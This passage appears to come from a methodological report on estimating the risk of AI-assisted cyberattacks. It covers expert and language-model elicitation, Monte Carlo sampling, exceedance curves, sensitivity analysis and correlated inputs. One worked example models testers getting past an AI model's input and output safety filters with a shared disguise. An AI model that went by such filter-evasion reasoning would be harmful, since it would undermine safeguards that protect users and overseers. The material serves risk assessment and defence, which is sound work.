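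An interval that includes 1 does not justify setting the uplift to zero. A lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) with the same interval has a mean of 1.47, slightly above the published estimate. If the baseline loss is $10 million a year and this ratio multiplies the success rate, the average loss with AI is $14.7 million a year. AI reduces the loss in about 15% of draws and more than doubles it in about 13%. Treating "no significant difference" as no effect would leave out the chance that the loss more than doubles.

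The draws below 1 also belong in the distribution, because AI may well have held some participants back. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Discarding the draws below 1 on the assumption that AI can't make attackers worse would raise the average increase from 47% to 58%.

Multiplying a probability in the tree by the ratio can give a result above 100%. For example, people without AI had a 55% success rate at growing cells, and multiplying that by 2.62 gives 145%. Modelling the change in odds instead avoids this. An analyst also shouldn't automatically apply the ratio once per step. Three steps with a ratio of 1.42 each would give a combined ratio of 2.9, but the model that Hong and colleagues used estimates only 1.32 for completing the three core tasks.

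The trial ran from June to August 2025 with AI models then available, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that current models could do. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and much of its difficulty lay in manual work that has no equivalent in a cyberattack. For the SaferAI models, it is more useful as a test of forecasters. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated success in both groups and expected AI to more than double it, but the actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

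### Incident records and the baseline

Analysts need baseline data from a period when AI made little difference to attackers. Murray and colleagues drew on the security press, government agencies, police and security companies, and many of their figures are two or three years old. As evidence that AI was of little use then, they cite GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, which solved only 12.5% of the 40 hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark.

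Old data reflect old defences and old criminal markets. Recent data already include some criminals' use of AI, so an analyst who takes a recent success rate as the baseline and multiplies it by the estimated uplift counts part of AI's effect twice.

The records are also incomplete. A company may report a successful break-in, but failed attempts often go unnoticed, so the number of attempts, n, needed for the Beta distribution is unknown. Even the number of successes is uncertain. Suppose a police force records 20 ransomware attacks of a certain kind in a year. If the true average rate is constant and the police know about every attack, a uniform prior gives a 90% probability that the rate is between 14 and 29 a year. If only 10% to 50% of victims report attacks, 20 reports could mean 40 to 200 attacks.

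The published notes on the small-firm ransomware model show how large the gaps in the evidence are. For the step in which the attacker runs malicious code, the team found that suspicious scripts caused 6% of one security company's alerts, and that about half of companies had advanced detection tools. Neither figure measures how often attackers succeed. The team's best guess for the success rate was 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and the team warned that "source material is weak".

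The absence of incidents can also be informative, as Murray and colleagues note for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline rate. If an event hasn't happened in 20 years and its rate is constant, a uniform prior on the rate gives a mean of one event every 20 years and a 95th percentile of about one every seven. This limit applies only to the past, and AI could raise the rate above it. Reports of AI incidents could help estimate that increase, but Murray and colleagues consider them too scarce for statistical analysis and not necessarily informative about newer models.

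With so little data, the baseline depends heavily on the experts who check it. To test this check, the SaferAI team sent one reviewer a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which it had changed, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The team had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, which he called "probably a little high", and he suggested about 60%. He also thought 90% was a little high for gaining administrator rights, which the team had raised from 70%. The third change cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%, and he replied that this step wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

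This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the baseline is accurate. The team had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and the falsified values differed from the originals by 20 to 65 percentage points. The published log covers only these three values, so it doesn't show whether he objected to genuine ones too. He also checked the numbers against his own beliefs, which come from the same thin evidence.

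### Asking experts

Murray and colleagues had no measurements of how AI would change each factor in the small-firm ransomware model, so they approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to estimate the uplift. The study followed the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answered alone and explained their reasoning. The group then discussed the answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and each expert gave final estimates. The experts did not have to agree.

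Each question described a hypothetical AI that could solve a certain benchmark task, and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. For example, an expert might estimate how often ransomware groups would get into a network if they had an AI at the level of a particular Cybench task. The expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, compared with asking everyone for, say, a 90% interval.

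To save expert time, the team did not ask about steps with a baseline success probability of at least 85%. This has little effect on the model's accuracy, since even perfect AI assistance could raise the success rate at such a step by at most 18% relative to baseline.

The team checked whether the ranges were sensible by calculating, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain, and should give a wider range. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, and averaged 0.38. So some experts seem to have set their ranges with little regard for how unusual their views were.

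The calculation compares experts only with each other, so an expert with a low correlation may be the only one who is right, and a group with high correlations could share a mistake. The forecasts for the biology trial show why a shared mistake is a concern. The SaferAI estimates are harder to check because nobody has observed the success rate of ransomware groups with an AI of exactly the specified ability.

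The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm per success, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason is that quantities have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues think some of the disagreement also reflects uncertainty about what solving a hard benchmark task would mean for real attacks.

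A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, as if a more capable AI would make no difference. With only nine experts, one such answer can noticeably change an average.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

To use the experts' answers, an analyst has to know which benchmark tasks current AI can solve. When the SaferAI team ran its simulations in October 2025, it used a Cybench score of 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other benchmark, Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), tests whether AI can detect, exploit and fix flaws in 25 real software systems whose owners pay people to find them. The team used a score of 12.5%, which an OpenAI coding agent achieved on the detection tasks. The best scores were 67.5% for exploiting flaws and 90%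 for fixing them.

These Cybench figures are now out of date. *Section 3*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's April 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives both Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 100% on 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the best models. The SaferAI team had picked Cybench partly because models were still far from solving all of it. The team's estimates for a then-hypothetical AI that solves every Cybench task now describe existing models.

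Cybench also no longer separates these models. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22, but the SaferAI risk models would give them the same capability level on every factor tied to Cybench.

BountyBench is harder to update. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists results for ten models and agents on 24 items, but only 28% of the possible combinations have a result, and the leading models of 2026 have no well-known score. The team used this benchmark for the factors that involve exploiting software and working inside real companies' systems, so an analyst has to guess the current level for an important part of the model. The analyst can assign a probability to each level, as in the earlier example with a weak and a strong AI.

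Benchmark scores also measure something different from what the experts were asked about. Murray and colleagues told the experts to imagine an AI that solves the hardest task, and all easier ones, more than nine times out of ten. A benchmark score usually comes from one try at each task. A model can score 55% by reliably solving 22 of 40 tasks, or by having about a 55% chance of solving each one. The experts had the first kind of model in mind, so using their answers for the second could overstate how much attackers can depend on it.

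### Language models in place of experts

Nine experts gave estimates for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the SaferAI team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as one who leads simulated attacks on large companies. Each simulated specialist first analysed the benchmark task and then gave an estimate, a range and a level of confidence. The team didn't run a second round because doing so hadn't improved the answers much in early experiments. One human expert checked all the uplift values for plausibility.

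Murray and colleagues compared language model and human estimates on the small-firm ransomware model. For probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were often lower, by as much as 70%. The risk equation multiplies three quantities, so these differences can compound. In some cases, the estimated increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

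The good match on probabilities is less reassuring than it looks, because the team gave the model the baseline for each step, and a probability can't move far from a high baseline. Small differences also compound, so if the probabilities of seven steps are each 6% lower, their product is 35% lower.

It isn't clear whether the language model's estimates or the human experts' are more accurate. The team says that its estimates of total risk may be too low because of the language model. But the model gave lower estimates than the experts of how much an AI that solves all of Cybench would help real attackers, on the grounds that the benchmark consists only of hacking exercises. That reasoning is sensible, and human forecasters expected too much from AI in the biology trial.

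The language model's ranges deserve less trust than its best guesses. The simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the humans did and gave narrower ranges, especially for highly capable AI, even though the prompt told the model that it had been overconfident in the past. The same model wrote the answers for all five specialists, so their opinions aren't independent and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In some cases the model also predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt stated that this AI could solve the easier ones too.

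### Fitting a curve to the answers

A Monte Carlo simulation draws from a full distribution, but an expert gives only a few numbers. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to those numbers. Suppose an expert's best guess for the probability of a step is 40%, and the expert is 80% confident that it lies between 20% and 70%. Beta(3, 4) fits these answers well, because it peaks at 40% and has an 83% chance of falling within the range.

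A Beta distribution only allows values between 0% and 100%, and it can be strongly skewed in either direction. But using one adds details that the expert never gave. Beta(3, 4) puts the chance that the true rate is above 90% at about 1 in 800. The expert, who said only that values outside the range were unlikely, might have put that chance at 1 in 50.

For quantities, the team uses the PERT distribution. This is a Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is fixed by the formula:

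mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The weight on the most likely value, 4 by convention, determines how tightly the distribution clusters around its peak. The team treats the expert's lowest and highest plausible values as percentiles and searches for the minimum a and maximum b that fit them best, so values outside the expert's range remain possible.

The lognormal distribution is a common alternative. It assumes that the expert's errors are multiplicative, so that the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. It has no maximum. Suppose an expert thinks that a ransomware group most likely makes about 200 attempts a year, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000. Both distributions match these answers closely:

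| Attempts per group per year | PERT | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 100 | 100 |
| Most likely value | 203 | 194 |
| Mean | 452 | 404 |
| 95th percentile | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99th percentile | 1,250 | 1,610 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1,490 | 2,750 |
| Maximum | 1,850 | None |

The PERT distribution has the higher mean because it puts more weight on moderately high values. But it gives values above 1,850 zero probability, while the lognormal gives them about 0.6%. The expert's answers give no reason to prefer either distribution. An analyst who misread the interval as the absolute limits, and entered 100 and 1,000 as a and b, would get a mean of only 317.

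Murray and colleagues mention the lognormal as an option for costs, but use Beta and PERT throughout to keep the method simple. Both distributions have a maximum, which makes sense for attempts because a group of ten people has only so many hours in a year. A maximum is harder to justify for the harm from a successful attack, because malware can spread far beyond its first victim. Even a lognormal may understate this harm, since its probabilities eventually fall faster than those of the power-law distributions that analysts often use for extreme losses. Analysts can choose between distributions by asking experts about the tail, for example which value they think has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. An answer of 1,200 attempts would favour the PERT distribution in the table, and an answer of 1,600 would favour the lognormal.

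## Drawing samples and reading the outcome distribution

Once every risk factor has an input distribution, a computer can estimate the outcome distribution by drawing samples. For example, an invented scenario has five independent factors: the number of attacks criminals attempt in a year, the success probabilities of three steps, and the damage per successful attack. Each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps.

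| Risk factor | Input distribution | Median | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Lognormal | 200 | 285 | 50 to 800 |
| Success at step 1 | Beta(2, 8) | 18% | 20% | 4% to 43% |
| Success at step 2 | Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Success at step 3 | Beta(6, 4) | 61% | 60% | 34% to 83% |
| Damage per success | Lognormal | $1m | $2.7m | $0.1m to $10m |

The computer then works as follows:

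1. Draw one value for every risk factor from its input distribution.
2. Evaluate the tree with those values. Here that means multiplying the attempts, the three probabilities and the damage, which gives an expected annual loss.
3. Store the result.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, usually thousands of times.
5. Sort the stored results from smallest to largest.

To draw a value in step 1, the computer can generate a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching percentile of the input distribution. For example, a random number of 0.81 gives the 81st percentile of the distribution of attempts, about 420 a year.

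In the SaferAI models, the computer starts with the AI's capability and follows the network's arrows, so that each value can depend on the ones before it. For each draw, Murray and colleagues also pick one expert at random and sample every factor from that expert's distributions. The outcome distribution is therefore a mixture of the experts' views and can have several peaks if they disagree strongly.

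### Three draws by hand

Here are three draws that the computer might produce in the invented scenario.

| Draw | Attempts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Successes per year | Damage per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 12% | 55% | 62% | 6.1 | $0.6m | $3.7m |
| B | 420 | 25% | 45% | 70% | 33.1 | $3m | $99.2m |
| C | 90 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 5.4 | $0.3m | $1.6m |

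Draw B accounts for 95% of the three losses combined, although none of its five values is extreme. The highest, attempts, is only at the 81st percentile of its own distribution. But four of the five values are above their medians, and the product of all five is at about the 91st percentile of the outcome distribution.

With enough draws, the mean expected loss settles at about $46 million a year and the median at about $9 million, with a 90% interval from roughly $0.4 million to $180 million. The mean is exact, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The median and the interval are close approximations that treat the outcome as lognormal. Multiplying the five medians gives $11 million, which is near the median but less than a quarter of the mean.

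### Why the mean exceeds the median

When uncertain factors are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If the median loss is $9 million, a loss 20 times the median would be $180 million, which is $171 million above it. A loss one twentieth of the median would be $0.45 million, which is less than $9 million below it. The two losses are about equally likely, but the larger one moves the mean far more.

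The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of several independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The product itself therefore tends towards a lognormal distribution, for which:

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

Here σ² is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the natural logarithm of the outcome. In the example σ² is 3.4, so the formula gives a mean about 5.5 times the median. The true ratio is closer to 5 because a probability can't exceed 1, so it adds less to the upper tail than a lognormal factor would.

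Knowing less therefore raises the mean. If the analyst widened the 90% interval for damage from $0.1–10 million to $0.05–20 million and kept the median at $1 million, the mean expected loss would almost double, to $90 million, even though nothing about the attackers had changed. The mean should rise in this case because very large losses have become more plausible.

More seriously, the mean depends on the part of the distribution that experts know least about. The top 5% of draws contribute about 55% of the mean. Capping the damage per success at $10 million, its 95th percentile, would lower the mean from $46 million to $36 million and hardly change the median. As with the attempts in the previous section, a best guess and a 90% interval don't determine whether damage has such a cap.

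Only about 19% of draws are above the mean, and a typical draw is well below it. In a lognormal distribution, the mean is higher than the 75th percentile whenever the 90% interval spans more than a factor of about 85. The human experts' outcome distribution for the SaferAI ransomware model had a mean above the 75th percentile, so if that distribution is approximately lognormal, its 90% interval is at least that wide.

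### Expected loss and the loss in a given year

Each stored result is an average over many hypothetical years in which the drawn values stay the same. In draw A, criminals succeed 6.1 times a year on average, although the number of successful attacks in any single year is a whole number.

To get a distribution of the loss in a given year, the analyst needs two loops:

1. In the outer loop, draw one value for every unknown parameter, such as the attempt rate, the success probabilities and the average damage. This is the epistemic uncertainty.
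2. In the inner loop, hold those values fixed and simulate many possible years. For each year, draw how many attacks succeed and how much damage each one does. This is the aleatory uncertainty.
3. Store the yearly losses, return to the outer loop and draw new parameters.

If attacks are independent and happen at a steady average rate of λ successes a year, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution:

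P(k successes in a year) = λᵏ × exp(−λ) / k!

In draw A, λ = 6.1, so nine or more attacks succeed in about 17% of years. If every success costs exactly $0.6 million, as in that draw, the loss exceeds $5 million in those years, although the expected loss is $3.7 million. The loss exceeds $5 million in almost every year in draw B and almost no years in draw C. Across the three draws, the chance that a year's loss exceeds $5 million averages 39%.

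An analyst who only wants the overall distribution of yearly losses can simulate a single year for each outer draw, which takes hardly more computation than the one-loop method. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires the full inner loop, which lets the analyst report that the chance of a loss above $5 million is 17% if the world is like draw A and close to 100% if it is like draw B. A decision-maker who saw only the overall figure of 39% would not know that better evidence could move it close to 0 or 100%.

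In the worked example, the inner loop adds little to the spread. The standard deviation of the expected annual loss is $213 million. The standard deviation of the actual yearly loss is $215 million if all attacks within a draw do equal damage, and $232 million if the standard deviation of damage per attack is three times its average. With 17 successful attacks in an average year, random variation mostly averages out, so most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the averages.

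When attacks are rare, losses can vary widely from year to year even if the expected loss is known exactly. Suppose analysts know that a type of infrastructure attack succeeds once in 50 years on average and that each success costs $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and a one-loop calculation of expected loss would give that value on every draw. But about 98% of years have no loss, and the rest have a loss of $5 billion or more. An insurer or government that held only $100 million in reserve could not cover the loss from even one successful attack.

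Murray and colleagues list the two-loop method as a possible extension, which they left out to keep a first version simple, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. Their one-loop calculation supports claims about expected annual damage, but not about the damage in an actual year. In the introduction to their methodology paper, they describe being 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds some amount, which the calculation can support. In the abstract, however, they offer claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", which most readers would take to be about an actual year.

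The same distinction matters when experts state their ranges. In the worked example, $0.1–10 million is the analyst's uncertainty about the average damage. If the expert instead meant that individual attacks range from $0.1 million to $10 million, and that the average is known to be $2.7 million, the mean expected loss is still $46 million. But the median rises from $9 million to about $25 million, the 90% interval narrows to roughly $3–150 million, and the chance that the expected loss exceeds $50 million rises from 17% to 27%. Murray and colleagues tried to prevent this confusion by asking the language model for an interval "reflecting your confidence in your estimation, not reflecting variance within a population".

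### Percentiles and exceedance curves

Sorting the results makes the percentiles easy to find. Out of 10,000 sorted draws, the 500th is the 5th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,500th is the 95th percentile. Plotting the share of draws above every possible threshold gives an exceedance curve, which starts near 100% for small amounts and falls towards zero. These are some points on the curve for the worked example:

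| Expected annual loss above | Probability |
|---|---|
| $1m | 88% |
| $10m | 48% |
| $50m | 17% |
| $100m | 9% |
| $200m | 4% |
| $500m | 1.3% |
| $1bn | 0.4% |

An exceedance curve is usually more useful than a plot of the distribution, because a decision-maker can look up the chance of exceeding the amount they care about. In the first section's example, the mean is $46 million, which is below the $50 million limit, but the chance of exceeding that limit is 17%, far above 5%. A rule therefore has to state whether it applies to the mean or to the chance of exceeding the limit. Otherwise a regulator and a developer could agree on every input and still disagree about whether the system is safe enough.

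The two-loop method produces an exceedance curve for each outer draw, which shows the chance that a single year's loss exceeds each amount. The analyst can plot the curves together as a band or average them into one. The band's width at a given loss shows how much of the uncertainty about the chance of exceeding that loss could be resolved with better evidence.

Comparing the tails of two distributions is harder when one has much larger losses overall. To correct for this, Murray and colleagues subtract the median from every result and divide by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the worked example, those percentiles are about $2.6 million and $31 million. On this scale, the 95th percentile is almost 6 units above the median and the 5th percentile is 0.3 units below it. In a normal distribution, both would be 1.2 units away. The rescaled figures describe only the shape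 of the distribution, so a harmless scenario can have a heavier tail than a dangerous one.

### Which input causes the spread

An interval from $0.4 million to $180 million isn't much help to anyone, so the obvious next question is which input to study further. For a product of independent factors there is a simple answer. The logarithms add up, so their variances do too:

Var(ln loss) = Var(ln attempts) + Var(ln p₁) + Var(ln p₂) + Var(ln p₃) + Var(ln damage)

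In the example, damage accounts for about 58% of the total uncertainty, attempts for 21% and the three steps for 22% (rounded). Most of the steps' share comes from step 1, whose success rate could plausibly be from 4% to 43%. Knowing the average damage exactly would shrink the ratio between the ends of the 90% interval from about 430 to about 50. Knowing the success rate of step 3 exactly would only reduce it to about 400.

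These shares measure uncertainty rather than influence. Halving the success rate of step 3 would halve the expected loss, just as halving the damage would. Step 3 has a small share only because the analyst is already fairly sure about it. A researcher could therefore rank the steps by these shares to choose what to measure next, but a defender should not use that ranking to decide where to spend money.

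Taking the logarithm also greatly affects the answer. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes several measures that divide up the variance of the outcome itself, which here would be in squared dollars. A Sobol' main index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned one factor exactly. A total index is the share that would remain if the analyst learned everything except that factor. The two indices differ when factors interact. For example, uncertainty about damage matters more in draws with many successful attacks. Shapley values, which come from game theory, split each interaction among the factors involved so that the shares add up to 100%.

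| Risk factor | Share of log variance | Main index | Total index | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 58% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Attempts | 21% | 5% | 53% | 26% |
| Step 1 | 16% | 2% | 28% | 12% |
| Step 2 | 3% | Under 1% | 9% | 4% |
| Step 3 | 2% | Under 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Sum | 100% | 35% | 186% | 100% |

All four measures rank the factors in the same order, but damage's share of the uncertainty is 28%, 56%, 58% or 90%, depending on the measure. The main indices add up to only 35% because nearly two thirds of the variance in dollars comes from interactions. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every factor involved.

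All of these measures rely on variance, which is only one summary of a distribution and, when the distribution is lopsided, depends mostly on a few enormous losses. In *A new uncertainty importance measure*, Borgonovo (2007) points out that variance is enough to describe a decision-maker's uncertainty only in special cases, such as when the outcome follows a bell curve. He proposes an alternative that uses the whole outcome distribution.

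Borgonovo's measure, called delta, compares the outcome distribution before and after the analyst learns one factor. To calculate it for damage, the analyst fixes damage at one value, draws the other factors as usual, and plots the new distribution over the original. The area between the two curves shows how far the distribution has shifted. The analyst repeats this for many values of damage, drawn from its input distribution, then takes the average area and halves it:

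δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y given xᵢ) | dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the outcome, f(y given xᵢ) is its density when factor i has the value xᵢ, and E is the average over the values of that factor. Delta is 0 if the outcome doesn't depend on the factor, and 1 for all the factors taken together. If a factor's delta is 0.2, learning its value would change the probability of exceeding any given threshold on the exceedance curve by at most 20 percentage points on average.

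Delta stays the same whether the analyst measures losses in dollars or log dollars, which avoids the problem in the table. It is also well defined when the inputs are correlated. But it is less intuitive than a share of the variance, and the deltas of the individual factors don't generally add up to 1.

If we treat the outcome in the worked example as lognormal, delta is about 0.35 for damage, 0.16 for attempts and 0.05 for step 3. Damage's share of the log variance is about 26 times that of step 3, but its delta is only about 7 times as large. Delta shows smaller relative differences between factors because, for small effects, it is roughly proportional to the correlation between the factor and the outcome, while the variance share is proportional to the square of that correlation.

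Francom and Nachtsheim found something similar when they applied both kinds of measure to a model of how metals behave under strain. One of its ten inputs explained about 70% of the variance on its own, and the next two about 10% and 5%. Under delta, the three inputs were closer in importance, and the second and third swapped ranks. Both kinds of measure identified the same inputs as unimportant, as they also did in Borgonovo's tests, so either is a reasonable guide to which inputs an analyst can ignore. Murray and colleagues use delta for their nine cyber models, so their factors could have similar deltas and still differ widely in their shares of the variance.

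### Which factor causes the uplift

Murray and colleagues also use Shapley values, but they divide up the uplift instead of the variance, to show how much each factor contributes to the change in risk when attackers get AI. In general, the method starts with every factor at its baseline mean and switches them one at a time to their means with AI, recording how much the risk rises at each switch. It then averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

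The order matters if the analyst measures the rise in dollars. Suppose AI multiplies the mean number of attempts in the worked example by 1.8 and the mean success rate of step 1 by 1.5. Switching the attempts first adds $36 million to the baseline of $46 million. Switching them after step 1 adds $55 million, because each extra attempt is now more likely to succeed. On a logarithmic scale, the attempts add ln 1.8 either way. Murray and colleagues use logarithms for this reason, and the averaging over orders becomes unnecessary. If gᵢ is the mean of factor i with AI divided by its baseline mean, the formula is:

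share of factor i = ln gᵢ / ( |ln g₁| + |ln g₂| + … + |ln gₙ| )

Suppose AI also reduces the mean damage per success by 10%, perhaps because the extra attacks hit smaller victims, and leaves steps 2 and 3 unchanged. The mean expected loss rises by a factor of 1.8 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.43, to $111 million. The shares are 54% for attempts, 37% for step 1 and −10% for damage. Their absolute values add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

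Damage is by far the largest source of uncertainty in this example, yet it slightly reduces the uplift. A policymaker should look at the attempts and step 1 to see what AI is changing, and fund better data on damage to estimate the loss more precisely.

Because the method compares means, a change in an expert's confidence can look like a change in risk. Suppose an expert puts the median damage at $1 million with or without AI, but gives a 90% interval of $0.1–10 million for the baseline and $0.2–5 million for attacks with AI. The mean damage falls from $2.7 million to $1.6 million, so the attribution shows AI making attacks 39% less harmful. Murray and colleagues think this effect, along with estimates that AI would hinder attackers, explains some of the negative shares in their results. An analyst can check for it by also comparing the medians, or by asking the expert whether the narrower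 range was intentional.

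## Inputs that rise and fall together

The worked example in the previous section drew its five factors independently, so a draw with many attempts was no more likely than any other to have high damage per success. Real inputs often have links, and these change the mean of a product as well as its spread:

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. When an analyst adds quantities, dependence between them changes the spread of the total but not its mean. Models of expected loss mostly multiply their inputs, so ignoring dependence can bias the mean.

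### The same unknown used twice

Suppose a developer protects an AI model with two filters of the same design, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. A dangerous request succeeds only if both filters fail. Testers have tried to get past one such filter eight times without success. With a uniform prior, the filter's failure probability p has a Beta(1, 9) distribution, whose mean is 0.1.

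Multiplying the two means gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But both filters have the same unknown p, so the chance that both fail is p², and its average is larger:

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p = 0.018

The average is higher because squaring p gives large values more weight. At the 95th percentile, p is 0.28 and both filters fail 8% of the time. With three such filters, the chance that all fail averages 0.0045, while independent draws would give 0.001. At an OR gate, independent draws slightly overestimate the risk. They would give a 0.19 chance that at least one of two filters fails, while the actual average is 0.182.

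Reactor analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Apostolakis and Kaplan described it in a 1981 paper. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) draw on that paper in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRA: probabilistic risk assessment), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC still listed this version as the latest in August 2026. In the manual's example, a system fails if neither of two valves opens, and analysts estimate both valves' failure probability from the same data. Treating the valves as independent understates the mean probability of system failure by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50.

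The remedy is to sample p once in each Monte Carlo draw and use that value for every component whose estimate comes from the same data. Drouin and colleagues point out that this is often less work than checking whether the correlation matters. Analysts usually drop combinations of failures whose probability is below some cutoff, and Drouin and colleagues warn that a combination can fall below it only because the analyst ignored the correlation. With a cutoff of 0.002, an analyst who multiplied the means would drop the case in which all three filters fail, although its average probability is more than twice the cutoff.

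The manual also describes a shortcut from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. If the combinations that account for most of the risk contain no correlated inputs, analysts can use single-number estimates as usual. This shortcut will rarely apply to models of AI misuse, because the same experts often estimate many steps from the same benchmark scores.

The effect shrinks as evidence about p improves. If more tests narrowed the distribution of p to Beta(10, 90), which has the same mean of 0.1, the chance that both filters fail would average 0.011, close to the simple product of 0.01.

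The same mistake can distort an estimate of uplift. Suppose AI multiplies the expected loss in the worked example by exactly 2.43, whatever the baseline is. An analyst who uses the same draws for the baseline and the case with AI will get a ratio of 2.43 every time. If the analyst draws the two cases separately, a high baseline loss will often be paired with a low loss from the AI case, and about 37% of the comparisons will wrongly show AI reducing the loss.

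### One cause behind several events

Two filters can also fail for the same reason. Suppose the analyst knows that each fails exactly 10% of the time, so there is no state-of-knowledge correlation. Half of each filter's failures come from a way of disguising requests that gets past both, and the other failures are independent. The disguise defeats both filters 5% of the time, and they both fail by coincidence another 0.3% of the time. Together they fail 5.3% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if all failures were independent.

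Testers have to attack both filters together to reveal this, because further tests of each filter on its own would keep showing a 10% failure rate. Drouin and colleagues stress that modelling a common cause does not account for state-of-knowledge correlation, or vice versa, so a model may need both.

For an attack, the most obvious common cause is the AI itself. A more capable model may improve every step and also let attackers make more attempts. A Bayesian network represents this with a shared parent node for the AI's capability, with arrows to each factor it affects. In this invented example, the steps are independent once the capability is fixed:

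| | Weak AI | Strong AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that attackers have it | 75% | 25% | |
| Attempts per year | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| Success at each of five steps | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Success of the whole attack | 0.24% | 16.8% | 4.4% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.24 | 50.4 | 12.8 |

An analyst who averaged each factor separately and then multiplied would get 150 × 0.4⁵, or 1.5 successful attacks a year. The correct average is more than eight times as high, because almost all the successes happen when the AI is strong and all six factors are therefore high.

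A shared parent also represents the reason the factors move together, so evidence about the parent updates all of them. If the analyst learned that attackers had the strong AI, the analyst would replace 12.8 with 50.4 without asking anyone for new estimates. However, someone has to identify the shared cause and estimate every factor at each of its levels.

### Attempts and damage

Sometimes analysts expect two quantities to move together but can't model the cause. In the worked example, the number of attempts and the damage per success both have lognormal distributions. If their logarithms have a correlation of ρ and follow a joint bell curve, the mean expected loss changes by this factor:

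exp(ρ × σ₁ × σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of attempts (0.84) and damage (1.40). A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the mean by 1.8, raising it from about $46 million to $82 million.

| Correlation of the logarithms | Mean expected loss | Chance of more than $50m |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | $14m | 4% |
| −0.5 | $25m | 12% |
| 0 | $46m | 17% |
| 0.5 | $82m | 21% |
| 1 | $148m | 24% |

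The median is about $9 million in every row. The last column again treats the outcome as lognormal. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 almost doubles the mean but adds only four percentage points to the chance of exceeding $50 million, because most of the extra loss comes in draws that were already above that amount. A limit on the mean is therefore more sensitive to the assumed correlation than a limit on the chance of exceeding $50 million.

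Even the sign of the correlation between the number of attempts and the damage per success is hard to guess. If attacks do more damage than the analyst thinks, they are probably more profitable and attract more attackers, which suggests a positive correlation. But if the number of attempts is high because criminals have automated attacks on small firms, the damage per success is probably low.

Evidence about the number of successful attacks can also make attempts and success rates negatively correlated. With independent draws, the 90% interval for successful attacks in the worked example runs from about 1 to 64 a year. Suppose police are confident that the true number is between 10 and 30. Then attempts and success rates can't both be very high or both very low. The analyst can discard every draw that puts successful attacks outside that range. The remaining draws will have the right negative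 correlation, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it.

### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. If F and G give the percentiles of x and y in their own distributions, the copula C gives the probability that both quantities are at or below those values:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

In ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, the computer picks a random percentile for each factor separately. With a copula, it picks the percentiles together. The most common version, the Gaussian copula, works like this for attempts and damage:

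1. Draw two independent numbers, z₁ and e, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
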